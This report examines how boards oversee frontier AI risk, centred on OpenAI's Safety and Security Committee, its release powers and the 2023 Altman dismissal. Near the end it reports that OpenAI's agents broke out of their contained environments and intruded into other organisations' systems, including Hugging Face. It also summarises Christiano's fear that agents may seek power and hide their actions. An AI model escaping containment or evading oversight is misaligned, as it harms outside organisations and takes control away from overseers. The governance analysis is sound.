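# Board oversight of frontier AI risk at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet

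## What a frontier safety framework can ask of a board

Board oversight of frontier AI risk is the directors' role in deciding whether a company's most capable AI models are safe enough to build, use and release. OpenAI and Anthropic exist mainly to develop such models. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, the parent of Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind, develop them alongside much larger businesses. Each of the five companies has a frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or AI systems that escape human control. In its framework, each company describes its tests and safeguards and specifies, sometimes in a line or two, who decides whether to go ahead.

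The first of these policies appeared in September 2023. They became an international expectation in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies voluntarily promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, has one paragraph on accountability inside the company. It commits the signatories to develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry them out. It does not mention boards of directors, so a company could keep the promise with a committee made up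 entirely of its own managers.

### From test result to decision

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. A typical framework starts with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. The company commits to testing whether a model has reached them, using methods that bring out everything the model can do. The framework also lists security measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and safeguards against misuse. Nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

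Usually, evaluators test the model and report the results, an internal group reviews the report and makes a recommendation, and an executive decides. A board may be informed or have a say. METR's extracts show that companies vary this process. At Meta, a leadership team approves the model or asks for more testing. Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has a Frontier AI Governance Board, but its members are four company officials, so it is part of management. At Magic, a coding startup, engineers alert both the directors and the leadership when a model passes a threshold. Of these companies, Naver, in South Korea, gives its board the largest role, since a working group picks the issues to raise and the board or its risk committee makes the final decision.

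*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that final authority typically rests with executives, though Naver is an exception. On oversight by a board risk committee, OpenAI and Naver each scored 90%, Anthropic 25%, and the other nine 10% or less. The paper graded published wording, mostly from 2025 versions, and cautions that a company's practice may be better or worse than its text.

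Newer rules go somewhat further than the Seoul text. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, must assign oversight of severe risks to "the management body in its supervisory function or another suitable independent body". In a US company that would ordinarily mean the board, though the Code allows a different body. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance practices but lets them choose those practices.

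### What directors do

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their boards. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In practice, directors let management (the chief executive and other officers) run the company. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. Directors also have a legal duty to monitor certain risks.

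Most boards at large US companies have eight to twelve directors and three or four committees, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*. A board committee is a group of directors to whom the full board delegates a subject, such as audit or pay, usually under a written charter. Delaware law allows a board to delegate nearly all its authority to a committee. A safety committee could therefore have the power to stop a product or only the right to a quarterly briefing, and it is impossible to tell which from its title.

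The full board meets a few times a year and works largely from papers that management prepares. The law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, although, according to Delaware's guide, they should read such material critically and "not accept it blindly".

### Public benefit corporations and control of the board

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider outsiders' interests only to the extent that doing so serves the stockholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026). Since 2013 Delaware has offered an alternative, the public benefit corporation (PBC), which both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company have adopted. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders'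 financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter.

The duty is loose. A director meets it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The people the company affects have no claim of their own, because the statute expressly provides that directors owe them no duty. The company must report to its stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years. Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or in a listed company at least $2 million worth of shares if that is less, can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

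The board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) that withholds a profitable model for safety reasons has a stronger legal defense than an ordinary board would. The advantage is limited, because an ordinary board can argue that a catastrophe would also hurt stockholders, and courts rarely second-guess business decisions. A PBC board that approves the model's release is also fairly safe legally.

Much then depends on who the directors are. Stockholders ordinarily elect them, and a majority of the voting shares can remove them. A company's charter can instead give one class of shares the right to elect some of the directors, and only that class can then remove those directors without cause. A nonprofit parent can hold such shares and so choose the board of a for-profit subsidiary, as can a trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe a trust they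 helped design as outside counsel, whose trustees elect directors through shares with almost no financial value. Founders can also keep shares with extra votes and outvote investors who own far more of the company. In each case, someone other than the main providers of capital decides who sits on the board.

### Five rights over a release

A board, or a related body such as a trust, can hold five kinds of rights over a model release. These rights differ in what the holder may do and in what happens if the holder stays silent.

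| Right | What it gives the holder | If the holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | To learn of a decision, before or after management makes it | The release goes ahead |
| Consultation | To give a view that the decision-maker may reject | The release goes ahead |
| Approval | A rule that the decision has no effect without the holder's consent | The release waits |
| Halt | Authority to stop or delay a release that management wants | The release goes ahead |
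| Appointment | Authority to elect and remove the directors who oversee management | The release goes ahead and the same directors stay |

Larkfield, an invented company, plans to release a model on 1 June. In its tests, people with basic training in biology got much further towards making a known pathogen when they had the model's help. Outside testers then tried fifty times to get past the filters meant to block such help, and succeeded four times. The safety staff want six weeks to repair the filters. The chief executive expects a competitor's release in mid-June and wants to keep the 1 June date.

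Suppose first that Larkfield's board has only a notification right, and a memo reaches the directors on 20 May. The right allows them only to ask questions and tell the chief executive that they are uneasy. As the board, they could still use their general authority over the company to order a delay, but one of them would have to call a special meeting and win a majority against management's advice within twelve days. A trust or an outside advisory council that received the same memo would lack that authority and could only object.

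A consultation right requires the chief executive to ask the directors before she decides, but it doesn't bind her to their answer. If they tell her to wait, she can still launch on 1 June. Their objection would be in writing before the launch, so she couldn't claim that nobody warned her if the model did harm, and that may make her hesitate.

An approval right shifts the burden to the chief executive, who must win a vote before the release. If the directors are split, or want another fortnight to read the test results, there is no release on 1 June. But approval can become routine, and directors who see only a two-page summary may give it in ten minutes at the end of a long agenda.

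Under halt power, management decides when to release a model, and the board can block or delay the release. For example, a release planned for 1 June goes ahead unless the board intervenes, but if the board orders a six-week delay, management must comply. Directors can stop only what they know about, so halt power is of very little use without a right to timely notice, and the two need to be read together in any company's documents.

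The last right, appointing directors, usually belongs to those the board answers to. A trust that elects most of Larkfield's directors cannot directly stop or change the June release. It can replace directors who allowed the release with others who will press the chief executive harder or dismiss her. Any effect is likely to come with the next model, unless the current directors foresee being replaced and act to avoid it.

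If the memo came on 3 June instead of 20 May, consulting the board would serve no purpose, and there would be nothing left to approve. A board with halt power could still make Larkfield switch off access to the model on its own servers, but anyone who had obtained dangerous instructions in the first two days would keep them. If Larkfield had published the weights, nobody could recall the downloaded copies. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as requiring the power to act "while intervention can still alter the outcome". It warns in particular about dissent that a company logs after the fact, which creates a record that someone heard the objection when it could no longer change anything.

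Even 20 May might be late. The same paper argues that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. By then Larkfield has chosen which tests to run, has perhaps used the model internally for months, and may have promised customers a date. Notice in April, when the first worrying results came in, would have given the directors less disruptive options.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also hold that a stop authority which nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". That standard is strict, because a chief executive may quietly postpone a launch she expects her board to refuse, and outsiders would never see that the board's authority had an effect. Still, it is a good reason to look at what boards have done as well as what their charters allow.

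### Boards as a check on management

The first argument for involving a board is that directors are removed from the launch and have no product team waiting on their answer. Stelling and colleagues note that in other high-risk industries, separating the people who assess a risk from those who make the decision helps keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. The board also has power over the chief executive, which no safety team has. Larkfield's safety staff work for the chief executive they are trying to restrain, but the directors can dismiss her. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who studied the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, want corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level AI safety committee.

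Directors are at a distance from the product team, but they still have financial incentives. They answer to stockholders who may want the June revenue as much as the chief executive does, and many own stock themselves. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), a paper on advisory bodies for AI companies, argues that the benefit of advising directors depends on whether they have expertise in risk, structures through which to use their power, and the will to act. Good advice achieves little if the board cares mainly about profits or prestige.

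Directors also have limited time. *Time Commitment*, a survey by the executive search firm Egon Zehnder, found that most respondents estimated that a single directorship takes 20 to 40 days a year, including preparation and informal conversations. In that time, directors have to cover strategy, accounts, pay and succession as well as any AI model.

Most directors do not come from a technical background. Among new directors at S&P 500 companies in 2026, 37% were current or former chief executives and 27% came from finance, according to Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot*. The Society for Corporate Governance's *S&P 500 Board Composition* (2026) puts the share from technology or telecommunications at 17%, and a career in telecommunications would not equip someone to judge whether a pathogen test was well designed. These figures cover large listed companies in general, though,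 and an AI developer can recruit differently or pay for independent advice.

A board's dependence on management for information is harder to fix. When the accounting firm EY asked directors what matters most to a board's effectiveness, 72% named the quality and flow of information from management, more than named any other factor (*Inside the Effective Board*). Henderson and Smith report in *The Effective Board* that some boards do better on this than others. At Larkfield, the chief executive who wants the launch also signs off the memo, in which "Testers defeated the filters four times in fifty" can become the equally true "the filters held in 92% of attempts".

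One remedy is to give the board a source of information that management does not control. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes a team inside the company that checks its risk management and reports directly to the board, independently of senior executives. He concedes that executives can capture such a team, and that its value depends on whether its members can recognise bad practices. Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for internal audit to seven of the twelve frameworks they scored, including those of OpenAI and Naver, the two companies that gave their boards the strongest role.

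## The powers and members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI gives its directors a larger role in model releases than most developers do, through the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee can stop a release, but it is less clear whether every release needs its consent. OpenAI's safety framework and its agreement with California's attorney general describe different procedures, and the company has not published the contract that might reconcile them.

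### From advice to oversight

OpenAI's safety framework gave its directors a role before the committee existed. In December 2023, a month after the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and he returned, the company published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework let the chief executive, or someone he designated, decide by default whether to develop or release a model, but the board could reverse the decision or order a different course (OpenAI, 2023).

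OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC on 28 May 2024, shortly after it began training its next frontier model. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment, so management supplied six of the nine original members. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, became the tenth member in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman, the executive whose judgment most needed checking, helped to write them. Its first task was to review OpenAI's safeguards within 90 days.

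After the review, the board restructured the committee and set out its new powers in a written consent dated 15 September 2024. OpenAI described them the next day in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. OpenAI no longer listed Altman, Taylor or any employee as a member. In April 2025, a company spokesperson declined to comment when Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, asked about Altman's departure from the committee.

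Management would now brief the committee on safety tests for major releases and send it regular technical reports on current and future models. The committee would also oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. This wording left open whether the committee could order a delay alone or needed the support of the whole board, including Altman. OpenAI also promised a new framework with defined criteria for launches, which the committee would approve.

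### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it could create an unprecedented one. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

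OpenAI's release decisions start with automated tests, which staff run on every frontier model the company plans to release, on major changes to existing models, and on powerful agents that only employees will use. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of leaders from across the company. SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If SAG needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by expert testers.

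When a model crosses a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report listing the ways the model could still lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the remaining risk. SAG then judges whether the protections reduce the risk enough. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower access.

SAG sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or a person he designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk. He can also act without SAG, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". SAG is hardly an independent check, since leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve renewable one-year terms. When OpenAI published version 2, its spokesperson told Obsolete that SAG's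 chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years. The framework does not name the other members.

A short paragraph at the end of this chain covers the SSC. OpenAI promises it "visibility into processes", and it can review decisions and require reports from management. The power to reverse a decision belongs to "the Board", as it did in the beta. No release has to wait for a committee vote, and management has no deadline for reporting to the committee. On this text, the full board, not the committee, can halt a release, and the release goes ahead if the directors do nothing.

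Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, had this procedure, and its internal advisory group recommended the six-week delay on 25 May. The chief executive could reject the advice the same day, accept the remaining risk and launch on 1 June. The directors would have a week to find out about the disagreement and overrule her.

Version 2 keeps the beta's wording on the board's power to overrule the chief executive almost unchanged. It changes what information directors receive without asking and how much influence they have over his advisers.

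| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee |
| Power to reverse it | Full board | Full board |
| Review of decisions | Full board | SSC |
| Routine reports to directors | Monthly risk report, plus other documents without a request | "Visibility into processes", and reports on request |
| Individual cases | SAG's chair sends a copy to the board | No copy specified |
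| Choice of SAG members | Chief executive, in consultation with the board | Chief executive |
| Outside checks on test results | The board can request an audit | OpenAI uses outside evaluators if it judges that a release needs them |

Directors may receive as much information as before, because OpenAI separately promised the committee briefings and regular reports in September 2024. But the framework no longer requires anyone to send directors the evidence on a particular model before its release. A director who doesn't know that SAG objected has little reason to ask for its report.

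Version 2 also gives the committee no specific role in two decisions where an outside view would be useful. The first is whether to lower OpenAI's safeguards after another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, which is when commercial pressure would be strongest. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than its rival. The second is whether to change the framework itself. Proposed changes go through SAG to the chief executive like any other case, with no mention of the committee approval that OpenAI promised in 2024.

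In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, without changing this chain. It did so to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Material changes to the new policy go to the SSC "for oversight", and also to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The company refers readers to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

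In August 2026, weeks after some of its models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

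In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, and it set no safeguard standards for that level. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity under the old framework, its first model at that level. Because of the delay, the directors had no published standard, agreed in advance, for judging management's safeguards for the most dangerous class of model.

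### What the October 2025 agreements add

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business, the operating company, as a public benefit corporation. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through a special class of shares. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the operating company's directors, and it can also remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fullest published terms on the Safety and Security Committee. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises similar terms.

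Both attorneys general required the SSC to remain a committee of the nonprofit. Its members therefore act for the nonprofit, whose directors owe duties to it, its mission and the public it serves. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity.

The committee's clearest power is to stop a release. Under the California agreement, it "has and will continue to have" authority to require safety measures, up to and including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee doesn't have to prove that management broke the Preparedness Framework or that SAG misread a test. If four successful attacks in fifty fell within Larkfield's published limits, a committee with this authority could still hold the model back. The agreement also settles the doubt left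 by the 2024 announcement, because the attorney general and OpenAI treat the authority as the committee's own.

A separate clause requires the nonprofit and the operating company to sign a contract about the operating company's actions on safety and security. The contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over those actions, in line with what the clause calls "current practice" before the restructuring. If this means an approval right in the ordinary sense, the committee would be in a much stronger position than under version 2.

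The words "effective" and "current practice" allow a weaker reading, in which the committee approves releases only in the sense that it hears about each one in time to stop it, without voting. When the parties signed, the published practice was version 2, under which the chief executive decides and directors may step in. Kolter's account supports the stronger reading. He testified in a 2026 trial that the committee had sometimes asked for more data before a "final review", which suggests that it reviews models before release. The contract would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published it, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring.

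The agreement is also vague about how much authority the committee has before a release. The approval right refers to safety practices in both "model development and deployment", which could include a decision to begin or continue training, but the halting clause mentions only releases. As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could stop a training run or restrict a model that only employees use.

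When committee members do make such a decision, they may consider only the mission. The operating company's charter forbids them to weigh stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest" on safety and security issues, and the same rule binds the company's board. Directors of an ordinary PBC, by contrast, have to balance profit against the public purpose.

That would rule out the argument that OpenAI needs the revenue from a June launch. But the mission is broader than safety. A member could vote for an early release because the model will help medical research, or because a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. Both arguments are about benefit to humanity, and both support the same decision as the company's commercial interests. Anyone who wasn't in the meeting would find it difficult to show that a director had really been thinking about revenue.

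Press descriptions of the committee's role are often simpler than these texts. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett described a "pretty active role" for it, including the right to control safety procedures and halt releases. The committee can halt releases, but "control" is too strong a word for its role in safety procedures. Under the California agreement, it oversees and reviews procedures that management writes and runs, with whatever approval right the contract adds.

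Some accounts call this the "final say", which is accurate only when the committee objects. Under the agreement, the chief executive has no right to release a model that the committee has halted. If the committee does not object, version 2 leaves the final decision to him, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the contract changes that. The nonprofit's board granted the committee its powers and could alter them, but the California agreement requires advance notice to the attorney general of any material change.

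### The members

The committee's publicly named members are the four directors from September 2024 and Paul Christiano, who announced his appointment on 9 September 2026. The business ties in the table come from Not For Private Gain, which listed them shortly before he joined.

| Member | Background | On the operating company's board? | Listed business tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, chair | Machine learning professor | No, but may attend as an observer | None |
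| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Yes | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes | None |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | He announced only a nonprofit seat | Joined after the list |

Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI, working on how to make AI systems act as people intend. Christiano (2026) explains his return in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, arguing that there is now a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over AI in the very near term. He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He presents these figures as his beliefs and does not claim to have a model that could make them precise.

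Christiano's argument starts with AI systems that do AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to automate this research fully within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. After that, better systems could help build even better ones, and progress might accelerate very quickly. Companies also train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which he fears could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide their actions. He cites recent incidents as evidence that the problem is no longer only theoretical.

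Christiano does not believe the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks the company could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He thinks developers could strengthen their safeguards, slow down where necessary, share evidence about risk and work towards common standards, but that government coordination is also needed. He says his appointment is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior and results they can verify.

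The danger Christiano describes could arise before any product launch, while OpenAI researchers train a model or use it to build the next one. The committee's best-documented power, however, applies at release. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level in self-improvement until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but the chief executive makes that decision too. How much Christiano can do about his main concern therefore depends on the unpublished contract, particularly whether its approval right covers training.

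### Independence, staff and information

In early September 2026 the nonprofit's board had ten members. All except Kolter also sat on the operating company's board, according to Not For Private Gain, which counted six members with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including Altman, Taylor and the heads of two OpenAI customers. D'Angelo was the only one of the six on the SSC. The committee is thus more independent than the full board, so it matters that the California agreement gives it its own halt power. Under version 2 alone, a majority of the full board would have to overrule Altman, who is one of its members.

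Three of the five SSC members still serve on both boards. They may have to consider the operating company's revenue plans in one meeting and disregard revenue when they discuss a model's safety in another the same day. The overlap also has advantages, because these members see the company's plans early, know its executives and can question management in either role. A committee drawn entirely from outside the operating company might have fewer conflicts of interest but hear about problems later.

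The agreements only partly address the overlap. They gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring, until late October 2026, to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano appears to be that director, if he has not also joined the operating company's board. His appointment would satisfy Delaware's version, which requires at least two such directors, including the SSC's chair. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit). A strict reader could take that to mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, although it would be odd to object to a newcomer with fewer ties to the operating company.

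As the other safeguard, directors who serve on both boards must take an annual course on their duties to each. Outside lawyers teach it with the chief compliance officer of the operating company, which the directors are supposed to oversee.

The California agreement sets few limits on who may sit on the SSC. Only the committee's chair is barred from the operating company's board. Every member of the operating company's audit, pay and nomination committees must be an independent director, but the agreement has no such rule for the SSC. It also would not prevent the board from putting Altman back on the committee.

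Kolter has better access to information than the chair of a typical board committee. He may attend every meeting of the operating company's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. This protects him from being left out of directors' discussions, but it doesn't help if management doesn't tell any director about a problem. To learn about such a problem, the committee has to use its power under version 2 to demand reports, and it must know what to ask for.

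Employees prepare those reports, and the teams responsible have changed often, so directors who meet a few times a year have had to keep learning whom to contact. Obsolete reported that by April 2025 only two of the five employees on the original committee still held the same or similar jobs. By then OpenAI had split its Preparedness team's work among several groups. Under the beta, that team was to write the board's monthly reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

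The committee would benefit from having its own staff. It lost its in-house experts when its employee members left in 2024, and OpenAI instead offered it "regular engagement" with the safety and security teams. Kolter and Christiano can read a technical report critically, but both are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to support its oversight of the operating company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive in early September.

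OpenAI may lend the committee staff without announcing it, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove that the committee works alone. The nonprofit is also in a strong position to ask for more support, because the California agreement obliges the operating company to provide, free of charge, the staff, research access and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

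## How OpenAI's boards have used their powers since 2023

OpenAI's directors have publicly overruled management once, in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) have since gained more explicit powers over releases. Neither is publicly known to have used these powers to delay, block or attach conditions to a release.

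### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's business, which was a subsidiary. Three of the six directors worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat, so four directors could dismiss Altman as chief executive without asking any investor.

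On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day. By Monday the board had appointed its second interim chief executive, and Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new AI research group to lead. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. On Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, after what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors.

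The investors could not vote the directors out, but they could make it easier for employees to leave and more expensive for them to stay under a new chief executive. According to the employees' letter, Microsoft had assured employees that it had jobs for all of them. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares, and that deal was in doubt as long as Altman was gone.

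Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and is now on the SSC. Bret Taylor became chair, and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers took the third seat. Fortune (2023) described Summers as less technical than Altman but similarly convinced of AI's benefits. Altman regained his seat in March 2024.

### Lack of power or lack of preparation

One explanation for the reversal is that the board's legal authority did not extend to the things that made OpenAI valuable. The directors could choose who ran the company, but they couldn't make its engineers stay or make Microsoft supply money and computing power. If most of the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with hardly anyone to build its models. In their letter, employees alleged that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But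 destroying the company might not have made AI any safer, because the same people would have carried on at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission.

The rival explanation is that the board had enough power and used it badly. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of its findings but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the directors who removed Altman had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct did not require removal. It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. According to the summary, they had not expected to destabilise the company.

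On this reading, a better-prepared board would have assembled its evidence, found a lasting successor, spoken to Microsoft first and told employees what Altman had done. Instead, the board gave staff one vague phrase about candour, which gave them little reason to support his removal, given their loyalty to him and the value of their shares.

Toner has since defended the secrecy, saying that Altman would have worked to undermine the board if he had learned of its plans. Preparing more openly would have increased that risk, since anyone the directors consulted could have warned him. Sutskever's reversal also casts some doubt on the view that a better explanation would have kept the staff's support. He knew the board's reasons far better than the staff did, and he still abandoned the decision once the company seemed likely to fall apart. Better preparation would probably have made the revolt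 smaller, but employees could still have left and Microsoft could still have hired them.

The episode is a poor guide to what would happen if directors stopped a release. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the board was not trying to hold back a dangerous model. Few employees would resign over a month's delay to a launch, which would affect them much less than the loss of a chief executive.

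The precedent of November 2023 matters more if a chief executive defies the board. The directors' last resort would be to dismiss him, and the current directors know that Sam Altman was reinstated within days of his dismissal and that three of the four directors who voted to remove him left the board.

### What directors said they had not been told

The directors' complaint about Altman's candour partly concerned product releases. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the OpenAI board had learned from Twitter about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, a year before the dismissal. She also alleged that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that directors therefore could not judge how well those processes worked.

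Taylor and Summers replied for the new board in *The Economist*. They wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming", and pointed to WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not caused the dismissal. They also argued that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That argument addresses whether the launch was important enough to report to the board, but does little to rebut Toner's factual claim that nobody reported it.

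The claim that Altman deliberately kept directors uninformed remains an allegation. He may not have thought the board needed to know about ChatGPT, a chat interface to an existing model, and few people at the time expected it to become one of the most widely used products in the world. But a board's right to be notified is unreliable if it depends on what management considers important. OpenAI promised in 2024 to brief the SSC on safety tests for "major model releases", and a new product built on an existing model could still fall outside that promise.

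### The committee's record up to 2025

OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was the first release in which the SSC had a documented role. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee had reviewed the model's safety test results and the criteria for judging whether it was fit to launch. The company did not mention any changes the committee had requested.

The dates weaken this evidence. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September, three days before the committee gained its new powers. Any review before the preview would have come from the original advisory committee, which probably still included Altman, and any later review would have been too late to affect the launch.

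Kolter, the committee's chair, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee can "do things like request delays of model releases" until certain safeguards are in place (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Requesting a delay is a weaker power than the authority to halt releases in the previous month's California agreement, though he may have been speaking loosely. He also said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

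Kolter described a broad remit that included weapons, cyberattacks and the effects of chatbots on users' mental health. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter, particularly if the committee could hire staff. He thought the commitments could be "a really big deal" or could have little effect in practice, and that outsiders could not yet tell which.

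Kolter testified at trial in 2026 that the committee had sometimes asked for more data before its final review, which is the best evidence that it does more than listen. Such a request could delay a launch by a day or a month, or not at all.

### The incidents of 2026 and the preparedness team

In mid-2026, OpenAI's AI agents repeatedly broke out of the environments meant to contain them and got into other organisations' computer systems. Almost immediately after the most serious case, the intrusion at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI (2026) announced that outside advisers were helping with its investigation and that the SSC was overseeing it. The company had imposed strict controls on its research infrastructure, which slowed research, and was regularly briefing the committee on the controls and their effects. A spokesperson repeated to Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the investigation,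 a day after Brockman had avoided journalists' questions about the incident.

This is the committee's fullest public role so far, and it concerned research inside the company, where it is least clear how far the committee's authority extends. OpenAI described briefings and oversight but did not say whether the committee had asked for any of the controls or could have kept them in place against management's wishes.

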